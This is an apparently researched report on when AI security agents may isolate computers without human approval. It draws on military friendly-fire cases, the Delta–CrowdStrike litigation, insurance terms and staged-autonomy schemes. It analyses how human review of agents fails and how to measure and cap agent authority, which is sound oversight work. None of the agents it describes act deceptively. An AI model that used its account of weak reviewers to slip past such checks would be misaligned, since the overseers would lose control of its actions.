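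After this, commanders wanted a second look before each launch. Hawley explains that the batteries put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. On April 2, one battery reported an incoming missile, and seconds later a second battery did too. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made both crews and their command center more confident.

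There was no missile. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars could create false missile tracks when they were close together and followed the same aircraft. Interference between the radars may have produced both reports, so the second did little to confirm the first.

Accounts of the launch differ. The Post reports that the command center ordered it. According to Hawley, the officer in charge said "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's own seeker then found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

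If Hawley is right, the new safeguard helped cause the accident, because the command that ended the pause also fired the missile. A company could make the same mistake when it pauses a security agent. If the agent queues forty isolations during the pause, lifting the pause could trigger all forty, including those for alerts that analysts have since dismissed. Clearing the queue first is safer.

Hawley adds that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile in flight, which Hawley considers unfair hindsight. Central Command decided against any discipline.

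### Two in eleven, or one in 20,500

The Defense Science Board (2005) still judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths.

The batteries engaged nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were mistakes. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the batteries fired on only one friendly flight in 20,500. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so mistakes made up a large share of the engagements even though the error rate per flight was tiny.

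The average, like Defender's 99% precision figure, combines categories with different results. By these counts, Patriots fired on only one target classified as an anti-radiation missile, and it was the Tornado, so the system had no correct firings in that category. This is a reason to grant a security agent authority separately for each type of alert.

### When the data were right and the people were wrong

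Human judgment failed in a different way on July 3, 1988, when the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. Although the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, the crew reported that it was descending toward them, as an attacking fighter might. They fired about four minutes after it appeared on radar, which gave them roughly four times as long to decide as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

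Early investigations blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. *Machine Failing* gives more weight to the displays. Aegis showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings from different times in their heads or on scratch paper. An engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam had argued during development for an indicator that would show this, but was overruled.

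Another possible cause is that Aegis changed the airliner's track number without alerting the crew. When they looked up the old number, it may already have been reassigned to a Navy aircraft landing far away. Office networks also reassign addresses between devices, so an analyst who looks up an address from an hour-old alert may get the records of a different laptop and approve isolating the wrong one.

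Better displays might have prevented the *Vincennes* mistake, so it is a poor argument for removing people from the decision. But it shows that adding a person can add errors as well as catch them. The formula for acting without approval leaves out the possibility that a reviewer turns a correct recommendation into a wrong action.

### What a reviewer needs

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on software's output instead of checking it. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, as the Patriot crews did, or to miss a problem because the software raised no alarm. Hawley concludes that unwarranted trust in the software was a major contributor to the Patriot losses, and he gives several reasons why supervision fails:

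- People can't stay alert for long when nothing happens. An Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."
- A long run of correct results makes people stop checking.
- Operators who only watch lose track of the situation, so they notice problems later and take longer to step in.
- Their skills fade, although supervising a complex system often takes more expertise than running a simple one.

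Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in 1992, but the Army instead reduced the crews' training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that a Navy investigation found that rushed training and failed equipment contributed when the Navy shot down one of its own F/A-18s.

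A veto therefore depends on time, independent information and practice. They combine by multiplication. Let *t* be the chance that the reviewer has time to look at a wrong request, *i* the chance that someone with time also has information that exposes the mistake, and *s* the chance that someone with both recognizes it and refuses. The share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches is then

*r* = *t* × *i* × *s*

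If these are 90%, 50% and 70%, the reviewer catches only about 32% of mistakes. In the earlier example of a server whose wrongful isolation cost $3 million, review was worth the delay only if *r* was at least 60%. Raising *i* to 90% brings *r* to 57%, still too low. Raising *s* to 90% as well brings *r* to 73%. For the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, *i* was close to zero, so more practice with the same screen would have helped very little.

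The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control of Patriot, with changes to the software, displays and training. Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise such a system at all. These views are compatible if operators have real decisions to make and the information they need, rather than only monitoring a screen.

Moving the decision to someone more senior can also fail. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defense. A ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can get senior permission, so Hawley thinks this effectively removed Patriot from the war. Iraq happened not to fire any more missiles that Patriot would have needed to intercept.

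### How often people approve without checking

Recent accounts describe the same weakness in other kinds of review. The Cipher Brief cites ProPublica's 2025 reporting on Microsoft's "digital escorts," US-based workers who carried out changes to government cloud systems for engineers in China. The escorts were less skilled than the engineers and often didn't understand the changes. It also cites reports that Israeli officers approved targets from an AI system called Lavender faster than they could meaningfully check them. The skipped reviews that a SOC manager described in the 2025–26 interviews fit the same pattern.

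These accounts show how review fails but not how often. The escorts were also checking people's work, not an AI agent's. The Cipher Brief notes that reviewers still catch errors in some workflows, including obvious ones that AI tends to miss.

A manager couldn't tell whether a reviewer is careful even from a precise approval rate. If 98% of an agent's requests are correct, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them and a careless one approves 100%, so a 99% approval rate doesn't show which kind of reviewer the company has.

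A better measure is the share of wrong requests that reviewers refuse. A company can add harmless test requests to the approval queue, such as one to isolate a server because of its normal nightly backup, and block them from taking effect if approved. If analysts refuse 16 of 20, the best estimate of *r* is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 56% to 94%, a range that includes the 60% threshold for the server. If they refuse 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%, which is enough to justify keeping the gate. The tests should arrive at ordinary times, including 2 a.m., because analysts who expect a test will check more carefully.

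If the reviewers do badly, The Cipher Brief describes two honest options for the company. It can slow the agent or narrow its work until people can properly check it, or it can admit that the agent is acting alone and design its controls for that.

### The limits on automatic missile defense

Hawley accepts automatic fire in some situations, such as when many ballistic missiles arrive at once and would overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot. US policy is similar. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

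Three senior officials normally have to approve a new autonomous weapon before development, and three must do so again before the military fields it. The directive exempts certain defensive systems from this extra review, though not from testing or the laws of war. The conditions for the exemption suggest limits for security agents too:

| Limit on automatic missile defense | Similar limit on a security agent |
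|---|---|
| Defends a particular base, ship or vehicle | Acts only on a listed group of workstations |
| Targets objects, such as incoming missiles, and not people | Acts only on a few well-tested types of alert |
| Intercepts time-critical attacks or attacks by many weapons at once | Skips approval only when an attack could spread before an analyst answers |
| Works under an operator's supervision | An on-call analyst can stop it and release machines |

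The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a version of most of these limits, so the limits alone aren't enough. Two other rules in the directive address what went wrong in 2003. Operators must be able to see clearly which actions are theirs and which the system will take. That might have prevented the confusion over "ready." An approved weapon also needs a new review if its software, targets or surroundings change substantially. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Army then used it in crowded skies, where mistaken identity was much more likely.

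The directive doesn't apply to cyberspace capabilities, so even the military's own security agents fall outside it. A company can borrow its ideas but can't cite it as a standard that permits or forbids automatic containment.

The rules for weapons may also have changed since 2023. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update by September 3 and a review every year. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and called for tighter definitions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defense bill would put the "appropriate levels" wording into law.

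CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a broader change, treating the software that selects targets as part of the weapon. The same reasoning applies when an agent gathers all the evidence an analyst sees before approving an isolation. The agent strongly influences the decision even if it has no permission to act, so the company should test the agent's investigations as carefully as its actions.

### How well the comparison fits

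Containment on a computer network is usually reversible and rarely lethal, which favors delegating more of it. A Patriot crew can abort a missile only during its short flight, but an analyst can release a laptop hours after an agent isolates it. That leaves time to check the logs and call the employee, so for workstations a later review can be more useful than a rushed approval beforehand. Security teams also have far more cases to learn from. Patriot fired on 11 targets in the whole war, too few to measure its accuracy well, while a large company might see that many automatic isolations in a week.

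Other differences favor delegating less. A ballistic missile has a distinctive speed and path, yet Patriot still mistook an aircraft for one. An intruder with a stolen password uses the same login page and often the same programs as the employee it belongs to. Faking a missile on radar takes special equipment, but a single program can be enough to plant false signs of an attack on a server.

Legitimate activity on a network may also outnumber attacks by even more than friendly flights outnumbered missiles in 2003. Suppose 10,000 employees each log in five times a day, and an intruder accounts for 15 of the 1.5 million logins in a month. If a detector wrongly flags one legitimate login in 20,500, the rate at which Patriot fired on friendly flights, it raises about 73 false alarms. Even if it catches all 15 of the intruder's logins, only 17% of its alarms are correct, compared with 82% of Patriot's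 engagements. An agent therefore needs more evidence than one unusual login before it acts.

The Tornado's failure to reply seemed to confirm that it was hostile, but the cause was probably a failed power supply. A security agent could also misread missing information. Many companies keep a calendar of planned IT work, and an agent might treat a missing entry as a sign of attack when an engineer forgot to add one. That mistake is easy to reverse on a workstation, but before isolating a payroll server, an analyst could call the engineer who runs it. The call takes a few minutes and gives the analyst information that doesn't come from the agent.

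## Delta v. CrowdStrike and who pays when automated defense causes an outage

When a mistaken action gets past every check, somebody has to pay for the damage. The best-known court case over who pays is Delta Air Lines' suit against CrowdStrike, which released a faulty file of detection rules in July 2024.

### Delta's claim and CrowdStrike's reply

Delta canceled about 7,000 flights over five days, disrupting travel for about 1.3 million customers. Delta Air Lines (2024) sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court that October on nine counts, including breach of contract, gross negligence, computer trespass and fraud. Delta says it lost more than $500 million out of pocket, as well as future revenue and goodwill.

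Delta's contract with CrowdStrike could keep it from recovering that much. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that the June 2022 agreement caps CrowdStrike's liability and excludes consequential damages, which are indirect losses such as missed sales. CrowdStrike's lawyer put the company's liability at less than $10 million, according to the Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). That is under 2% of what Delta says it lost, so how much Delta can recover depends mostly on whether it can avoid the contract's limits.

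CrowdStrike also blames Delta for the length of the disruption. American and United were running almost normally within three days, while Delta took five. CrowdStrike and Microsoft say Delta had aging IT systems and turned down offers of help. Courts generally don't award damages for losses a claimant could reasonably have avoided. If Delta lost the same amount each day and should have recovered in three days, it would be responsible for $200 million of the $500 million. The comparison is rough because the three airlines may not have relied equally on the computers that crashed.

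### What the judge let continue

CrowdStrike asked the court to dismiss eight of the nine counts. Its main argument was the economic loss rule, under which a company that loses only money through a broken contract normally has to sue under the contract. The company can sue in tort, for negligence for example, only if the other side also broke a legal duty that exists independently of the contract. Without this rule, liability caps would mean little, since almost any breach could also be called negligence.

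On May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let most of the claims continue:

| Claim | What Delta has to prove | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Gross negligence | CrowdStrike failed to take even slight care | Continues |
| Computer trespass | CrowdStrike knowingly interfered with Delta's computers without permission | Continues |
| Fraud | CrowdStrike deliberately misled Delta | Continues in part, over an alleged promise not to create an "unauthorized back door" |
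| Product liability and unfair business practices | A defective product or deceptive conduct | Delta had withdrawn both |

How much Delta can recover depends mostly on whether it can prove gross negligence, because in Georgia a contract can generally limit a company's liability for ordinary carelessness but not for gross negligence. Delta argued that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer. The judge also noted that CrowdStrike's president had said the company did something "horribly wrong." She found this enough for the claim to proceed under what she called "indulgent standards," as AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* reports. At this stage a court assumes the claimant's account is true, so Delta hasn't proved anything yet.

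The gross negligence claim may still fail. According to CrowdStrike, as reported in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*, the claim survived only because Delta alleged a "confidential relationship" between the companies, which courts rarely find in ordinary business deals. The judge also rejected Delta's general challenge to the economic loss rule, because two "successful, sophisticated business entities" could have avoided the rule in their contract.

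The trespass claim is about whether Delta permitted the update. Delta says it had chosen not to receive automatic updates. CrowdStrike replies that the subscription contract authorized it to access and update Delta's systems, according to ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*. Both could be partly right. Customers' update settings didn't cover rule files at the time, so Delta may have believed it had refused updates that it had no way to refuse. Defender's customers can misread its "semi" automation setting in the same way.

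News reports disagreed about who won. KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* emphasized the surviving claims, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* emphasized the cap. KSL's article describes the ruling more accurately, but Transportation Today's could be closer to right about how much CrowdStrike pays.

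In its report for the quarter ending April 30, 2026, CrowdStrike wrote that discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, was still going on. There appears to have been no trial or announced settlement since then.

### Where the other losses went

Passengers sued CrowdStrike too, but a federal court dismissed their case in June 2025. CrowdStrike (2025) explains that the federal Airline Deregulation Act blocks state-law claims about airline services, even against an airline's supplier. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. Passengers who sued Delta have had more success. *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reports that a federal judge let them pursue some claims the court had earlier dismissed.

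Delta therefore faces claims from its own customers while a contract may limit what it can recover from its supplier. A company that buys an automatic responder could easily end up in the same position.

CrowdStrike also recorded about $196 million in expenses from the outage through April 2026, after insurance, which is about 39% of the loss that Delta alone claims. This total combines the annual figures in CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* with the later quarterly report. CrowdStrike also offered settlements to some customers, which its insurers are covering in full.

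### A bad update and a bad judgment

The case is an imperfect guide to an agent's mistakes because the outage came from a defective file that crashed computers whether or not an intruder was present, not from a decision that Delta was under attack. Nobody argues that the crashes were a reasonable response to the evidence.

An agent can make a reasonable decision that turns out to be wrong. If its developer expects one mistaken isolation in a hundred, a single mistake doesn't show that the developer was careless, and running the agent once on a test computer wouldn't have revealed it. The customer would probably have to show that somebody set the agent up badly, for example by deploying it without limiting what it could do to servers, or left it running after similar mistakes.

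McAfee's mistaken quarantine of a Windows file in 2010 is a closer match. The company offered to pay reasonable repair expenses, but repairs often cost much less than the business lost while computers are down.

No court appears to have ruled on who pays when an AI security agent mistakenly contains a system. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case involved bad information and a few hundred dollars, so it is a weak precedent for an outage. But it fits a principle that *Don't Anoint the Agents* (Trent, 2026) states for security: "Delegating a task to an agent does not delegate the accountability." Under this principle, the company that delegates the task has to answer for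 the agent, though how much of the loss it can pass on depends largely on its contracts.

### A hospital's records server

Suppose a hospital hires a managed security provider, a company that watches its systems and responds to attacks. At 1 a.m., the provider's agent detects a huge transfer leaving the records server and isolates the server. The transfer was a planned copy to a new archive. Doctors go without the records for ten hours, and the hospital loses $4 million, or $400,000 an hour, mostly from postponed operations.

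The provider bought the agent from a software vendor, which uses a language model from a separate developer. The contracts and policy in this invented case have these terms:

- The provider owes the hospital at most one year's fees, or $600,000.
- The vendor owes the provider at most $200,000.
- The developer makes no promise that the model's decisions will be correct.
- The hospital's insurance covers accidental outages after the first eight hours, so it pays for two hours, or $800,000.

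The hospital's contract also has a prior authorization clause, which lists what the provider may do without asking. How the loss is divided depends on what that clause allowed and how carefully the provider acted.

| Who bears the loss | The clause allowed it | The clause forbade it | The clause forbade it and the provider was grossly negligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | $3.2 million | $2.6 million | $0 |
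| Insurer | $0.8 million | $0.8 million | $0 |
| Provider | $0 | $0.4 million | $3.8 million |
| Software vendor | $0 | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Model developer | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the clause allowed the agent to isolate any server that seemed to be leaking data, and the provider took reasonable care, the provider did what the hospital had agreed to. The hospital then bears any losses its insurance doesn't cover.

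In the middle case, the clause puts the records server off limits, but a bug causes the vendor's software to ignore the exclusion. The provider has broken the contract and pays up to its cap, then recovers $200,000 from the vendor. The right clause saves the hospital only $600,000, because the cap limits what it can recover for a breach. To recover its whole uninsured loss, the hospital would need a $3.2 million cap for unauthorized actions. The provider would probably charge more for that, but would also have a strong reason to test the exclusion list.

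In the last case, the provider had known about the bug for a month and left the agent running. If a court finds this grossly negligent and sets aside the limits in the provider's contract, the provider owes the full $4 million. The hospital's insurer gets its $800,000 back, because an insurer that has paid a claim can usually pursue whoever caused the loss. The vendor still owes the provider only $200,000.

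The developer pays nothing in any of these cases, even if its model misread the evidence. The hospital has no contract with the developer, and the economic loss rule would make it hard to sue without one.

An indemnity could move the loss again. It is a promise to cover someone else's losses, often from claims by outsiders. Suppose a doctor couldn't see a patient's allergy during the outage, gave the wrong drug, and the patient sued the hospital. If the provider had promised to indemnify the hospital for the agent's mistakes, the provider would pay. A provider can instead ask the customer to cover claims from any action the clause allows. A hospital that agreed to this could have to pay for lawsuits against the provider as well as those against itself.

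Standard vendor promises may not help a customer much after an outage. CrowdStrike reports that its customer contracts generally include indemnities for claims that its products infringe someone's intellectual property. Customers of its managed service, Falcon Complete, also get a limited warranty covering certain costs of a breach. The company describes no similar warranty for needless outages. A vendor that pays for missed attacks but not for mistaken containment has a financial reason to make its software act too readily, although it could also lose customers by disrupting them. A buyer can ask the vendor to cover both kinds of error.

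### Attack, failure or voluntary shutdown

The hospital's insurance payment was simple because the example assumed that the policy covered the outage. Real cyber policies often divide lost income by cause:

- **Security failure cover** pays when an attack interrupts the business.
- **System failure cover** pays for unplanned outages without an attack, such as a crash after a bad update.
- **Voluntary shutdown cover** pays when a company deliberately disconnects systems to limit an attack.

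A mistaken isolation doesn't fit neatly into any of these types of cover. There was no attack, so security failure cover may not apply. An insurer could argue that the system didn't fail, because the agent isolated the server on purpose. Voluntary shutdown cover may require a real attack or a reasonable belief in one, and some policies require a senior employee to make the decision. An agent's 95% confidence may not count as the hospital's belief. The hospital should ask its insurer for a written answer before it turns the agent on.

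If the provider had released the server after seven hours, the hospital would have lost $2.8 million, and its insurance would have paid nothing because the waiting period would not have ended. Insurance with a long waiting period is poorly suited to mistakes that are expensive but quick to reverse.

United Airlines' experience suggests that insurers do pay for large outages not caused by an attack, though some may resist. United had a "tower" of cyber policies, in which several insurers each cover part of a large loss. *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that, according to United, seven insurers paid and Homesite refused to pay its $5 million share. Homesite argues that third parties have already fully compensated the airline, according to *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* (Law360). If a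 court agrees, money that a customer gets from others after an outage could reduce what its insurer owes.

Some insurers have also begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Those policies mainly cover injuries and property damage, so an exclusion could affect the patient's claim but probably not the hospital's lost income. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion that would remove coverage for any use of AI from policies that include professional liability.

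That kind of exclusion could hurt the hospital even if it appeared only in the provider's policy. A small provider that owes $3.8 million and has no insurance to cover it may go bankrupt, and the hospital would then recover far less than the table suggests. Customers who check a provider's insurance should look at its exclusions as well as its limit.

### European law on products and outsourcing

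The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness, though they still have to prove the defect, the harm and the link between the two. Contracts can't exclude this liability.

If the hospital were in the EU, the patient who got the wrong drug could therefore sue the agent's vendor. The model developer could be liable too, as the maker of a defective component. The hospital could not use the directive to recover its $4 million, because only individuals can claim and lost business income isn't covered. The patient's claim would also depend on whether the agent was defective. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, so a court would have to decide how often a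 safe security agent may be wrong.

Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, EU financial firms that outsource technology stay fully responsible for meeting their own legal obligations. If a provider's agent isolated a bank's payment server, the bank couldn't answer its regulator by blaming the provider. DORA doesn't stop the bank from seeking compensation from the provider, but the amount would depend on their contract.

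### Being sued for acting too slowly

Making an agent wait for approval also carries legal risk, because an intruder may do more damage during the wait. Delta, the plaintiff in the CrowdStrike case, is now being sued over its own security. *Delta hit by cyberattack; lawsuits claim passport info exposed* (Manins, 2026) reports that customers are suing the airline, alleging that weak security exposed about 433,000 records. Delta says the claims have no merit.

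Security companies can face similar claims. In 2025 the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York refused to dismiss negligence and gross negligence claims by Celsius, a bankrupt cryptocurrency lender, against Cloudflare. Celsius says Cloudflare didn't adequately protect the process for issuing and managing a cryptocurrency platform's access keys. The claims concern weak protection in general, and no court appears to have held a company liable specifically for requiring a person to approve containment.

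A 1932 shipping case suggests how a court might assign liability. A US appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios then, but the court decided that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the opinion, later proposed a negligence test under which a precaution is required if it costs less than the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm.

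By that test, the risk of liability depends on the action. In the earlier cost example, a company would struggle to justify requiring approval before isolating the workstation, but it could much more easily defend requiring approval for the $3 million server.

Records of the decision could matter in either kind of lawsuit. A customer that opts out of Defender's attack disruption has to tell Microsoft why, and an opponent in court might later ask for that explanation. The customer would be in a better position if it also had the estimates it used at the time, including what a mistaken isolation would have cost and how quickly its analysts responded at night.

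## How an agent earns the authority to isolate computers on its own

Many of those estimates are guesses until a company has watched its own agent work. Companies usually improve them by giving the agent a little authority, recording how it does, and then deciding whether to give it more. The *Security Autonomy Matrix* compares this to medical residency, in which new doctors work under supervision before they perform procedures alone.

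An agent's authority to isolate workstations can grow in four stages. In the first, shadow mode, the agent records which computers it would isolate but doesn't touch them. Next, it isolates a computer only after an analyst approves. It then gets standing authority to isolate computers on its own within set limits. In the last stage, it acts without asking anyone, and people audit its work afterward.

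### Shadow mode

Suppose the accounts clerk's employer starts its agent in shadow mode. At 2 a.m. the agent records that it would have isolated the clerk's workstation, while the on-call analyst handles the alert as usual. A later investigation establishes whether there was an intruder. After a few months, the company can count the healthy machines the agent would have isolated and the attacks it would have ignored. It can also work out how many minutes the agent would have saved.

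Kapoor, who is building a product to enforce his framework, recommends that shadow-mode records include at least the proposed action, any missing evidence, the reasons for not acting and the version of the policy that applied. The company also needs to record whether the agent turned out to be right, which isn't on his list, so that it can calculate an error rate.

Shadow mode tests the agent's choices but not their side effects. Because the clerk's workstation stays connected, nobody discovers that it also sends the night's supplier payments, or that it won't reconnect properly after being released from isolation. It also reveals little about the agent's later decisions, because the intruder reacts to what the analyst does, not what the agent would have done. The company can learn some of what shadow mode misses by isolating a few volunteers' workstations during working hours and timing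 how long the help desk takes to release them.

Many organizations don't collect this kind of evidence. In a survey of 536 security and IT professionals, 41% said they check AI by running it in parallel with older systems (Bromiley, 2026, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*). Only 37% track precision, and 25% track the share of real threats the AI catches. About two-thirds said an AI security tool had misled them at least once in the past year.

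### Approval of each isolation

The matrix has no shadow stage. Its sample row for isolating computers starts at L2, where an analyst approves each isolation. These isolations are real, so side effects start to appear. The row's two safeguards are that every isolation pages the on-call lead and that the help desk can release a machine within minutes.

The approval record is less useful than it looks because it measures how often reviewers agree with the agent, and reviewers can be wrong or inattentive. Suppose 10% of the agent's requests are wrong and it makes 20 requests in a quarter. A perfect reviewer would refuse at least one of them 88% of the time. A reviewer who catches only 32% of mistakes, as in the earlier example of a weak veto, would approve all 20 about 52% of the time, giving the agent a perfect record for the quarter despite its 10% error rate.

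Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, warns that the biggest AI risk in a SOC is an analyst who trusts a bad tool, rather than the tool itself. In that survey, 79% of respondents used AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. An analyst who consults an AI tool informally probably leaves no approval record.

*When Attacks Move in Seconds*, by the managed security provider Ontinue, advises companies to make sure that automated actions match what skilled analysts would do. It also advises checking that the analysts' own responses are consistent, because an agent can't match two analysts who disagree. A better test than agreement with analysts is to have someone other than the approver investigate each isolated machine and record whether it was compromised.

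### What a clean quarter proves

In the sample row, the agent can be promoted to L3 after three months of accurate isolations. The row doesn't set a minimum number of isolations for that period, although a few accurate ones would be weaker evidence of reliability than many.

If the agent's true error rate is *e*, the chance that it gets *n* isolations right in a row is (1 − *e*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

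(1 − *e*)^*n* = 0.05

For small error rates, the solution is close to 3/*n*. After 20 isolations without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 isolations with no errors, or about 470 with one error. The table gives the chance that an agent produces a clean record by luck.

| True error rate | 20 isolations | 100 isolations | 300 isolations |
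|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| 10% | 12% | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 30% | 0.1% | Almost zero | Almost zero |

Twenty isolations without a mistake would rule out an agent as bad as the models in Barnes's experiment, which were wrong about 30% of the time. But an agent that is wrong 5% of the time would pass the same test more than a third of the time. At 20 isolations a quarter, the company would need almost four years to reach 300 isolations.

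The agent may not need 300 clean isolations. By the earlier estimate, isolating the clerk's workstation is worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is more than about 5%, so an error rate of 14% is easily low enough. For the server whose wrongful isolation costs $3 million, the highest acceptable error rate is about 8%, and the agent needs about 38 clean isolations to show that it meets that limit. Few companies isolate that many servers in a year. The length of a trial should therefore depend on what a mistake costs rather than being a fixed period such as a quarter.

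The calculation also assumes that the isolations are independent, which they often aren't. If the correlation between errors is just 0.01, 300 isolations provide roughly as much evidence as 75 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 4%.

Rare, severe mistakes are harder to rule out in a trial. Suppose one workstation in 500 does a hidden job, like the clerk's supplier payments, and wrongly isolating it costs $1 million. This raises the average cost of a wrong isolation from $300 to $2,300. Yet if three of the trial's 300 isolations are wrong, the chance that any of them hits such a machine is only 0.6%. Asking each department what its computers do would find more of these machines than a longer trial would.

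An agent's record against last quarter's intruders may not predict how well it handles the next ones, because attackers also change. *After Mythos* (Andress, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that the hacking ability of leading AI models doubles every 4.7 months, which means it grows by more than half in one quarter.

### Standing authority, demotion and expiry

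After the promotion, the agent may isolate up to five workstations per incident on its own when a high-confidence detection fires. The incident response lead must still approve isolating any server or any workstation beyond the fifth. Only the accountable person can grant the promotion, however good the agent's record is.

The guide to the matrix describes a similar tool, Rob Fuller's Standing Authority Matrix, which lists actions that are "small and reversible by design." Each has a named approver and a documented way to undo it. Actions on the list run without approval, and all others need a person's approval. The list is easier to enforce than five levels, but it has no intermediate step for an agent that is still proving itself.

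A per-incident limit can fail to stop mass isolation. If a faulty update makes the detector flag 400 workstations, the software might open a separate incident for each one, and the agent could isolate all 400 without exceeding the limit. A company-wide cap prevents this.

In the sample row, two false isolations in a quarter return the agent to L2. That works reasonably well at 20 isolations a quarter, where an agent with a 10% error rate would trigger the demotion in 61% of quarters. But at 300 isolations a quarter, an agent with only a 1% error rate would trigger it in 80% of quarters. A large company would do better to set the trigger as a share of isolations, with a separate rule that a single severe mistake is enough for a demotion.

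The row also expires, and if nobody has renewed it, every permission above L2 drops to L2, including permission to read. An agent that runs 50 log searches per investigation would then need 50 approvals. In the guide, this inconvenience is meant to make the accountable person renew promptly, but an intruder could arrive before the renewal. It is safer to set the expiry for a weekday morning and keep a simple playbook running in case the renewal is late.

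The company also has to revisit the decision when the model changes significantly. The comparison with medical residents fails here, because a new model can make an agent with the same name behave differently overnight, and residents don't change that way. At 20 isolations a quarter, the company will probably get a new model long before the old one has 300 clean isolations.

The company can recover some of that evidence by saving the logs from past cases and running the new model on them in shadow mode, which might take hours instead of years. This tests only the model's choices, not the side effects of isolating a computer, but those depend mainly on the computer, so what the company learned about them under the old model still applies. Old cases can't test how the new model would handle new kinds of attack, so a short period of live shadow mode is still worthwhile.

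### Audit afterward

At L4 the agent would isolate computers without the limits on confidence and number. The sample row doesn't include this stage, and most companies have little reason to go that far with isolation. If the cap of five slows the response to real attacks, the accountable person can raise it to ten and still limit the damage from the agent's mistakes.

Audits are useful at L3 as well, especially for finding attacks the agent missed. Approval records don't include these, because the agent never requests approval for an alert it dismisses. Auditors can check a random sample of dismissed alerts, but even if they check 300 and find no missed attacks, the true share could still be up to 1%. An agent that dismisses 10,000 alerts a quarter could then be missing as many as 100 attacks. Staging harmless test attacks would give the company a more direct measure of how many the agent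 catches.

### Published rollouts

Microsoft has described a rollout of this kind for Defender's automatic attack disruption. The company runs new detectors in audit mode, then gradually releases those that meet its quality requirements. It reports that the resulting precision is at least 99%, but doesn't say how long the trials last or how many detections they include.

Microsoft can gather evidence far faster than any customer. Its customers together produce 68,000 disruptions a month, or 300 in a little over three hours, although any one new detector would account for only some of these. So it makes sense for a company to rely mainly on Microsoft's trials to judge the detector and to use its own trial to look for side effects.

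Managed security providers have published advice but few results. Vijilan's *Governing Autonomous Response* recommends first having people carry out the system's proposals, then letting the system take narrow, reversible actions such as isolating computers. SRA's *AI Automation Levels in Security Operations* (2026) recommends reviewing weeks or months of AI output before trusting its verdicts. It also applies the same quality standards to AI as to human analysts, which is fairer than expecting perfection.

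SRA lets AI close false alarms on its own at an earlier stage than it lets AI carry out responses a person has approved. For workstations, this order is questionable because wrongly closing a real alert usually does more harm than wrongly isolating a machine. SRA gives an example six-month target of 10% of alerts reaching the approved-response level, but no figures from an actual rollout.

### How many teams allow it

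Surveys from 2026 suggest that few security teams let AI act without approval. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, 14% of security professionals said AI could take some remediation actions on its own, while 70% said it could act only with human approval. Bromiley found that 7% of respondents using AI called their deployment fully autonomous.

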